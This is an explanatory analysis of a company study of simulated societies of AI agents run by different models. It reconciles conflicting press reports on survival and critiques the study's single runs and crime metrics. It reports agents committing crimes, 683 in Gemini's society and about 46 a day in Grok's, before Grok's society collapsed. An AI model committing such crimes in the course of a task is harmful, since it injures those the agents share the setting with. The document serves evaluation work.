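Gemini's society recorded 683 crimes and lasted all 15 days. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* reports that all of its agents survived. Fortune describes Claude's society as the only one to maintain order and its entire population. The two reports are consistent if Fortune means that only Claude's society did both.

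Grok's society and Gemini's both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Grok's had fewer crimes in total because it ended after four days, while Gemini's lasted, so the crime rate alone cannot explain why one survived and the other did not. In the mixed society, the number of crimes stopped rising at 352 when seven agents died. Most of the agents were then dead, so the flat count is not evidence that they had learned to get along.

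This company study ran each model only once, so it cannot separate the effect of the model from luck. It also did not vary crime, food or work separately. Repeated runs in which the agents received food automatically would show whether GPT-5 Mini's society died because its members did not provide for themselves. Evaluators should also divide crimes and useful work by the number of days agents were alive. A group that does nothing would then have a low score for work as well as a low crime rate.
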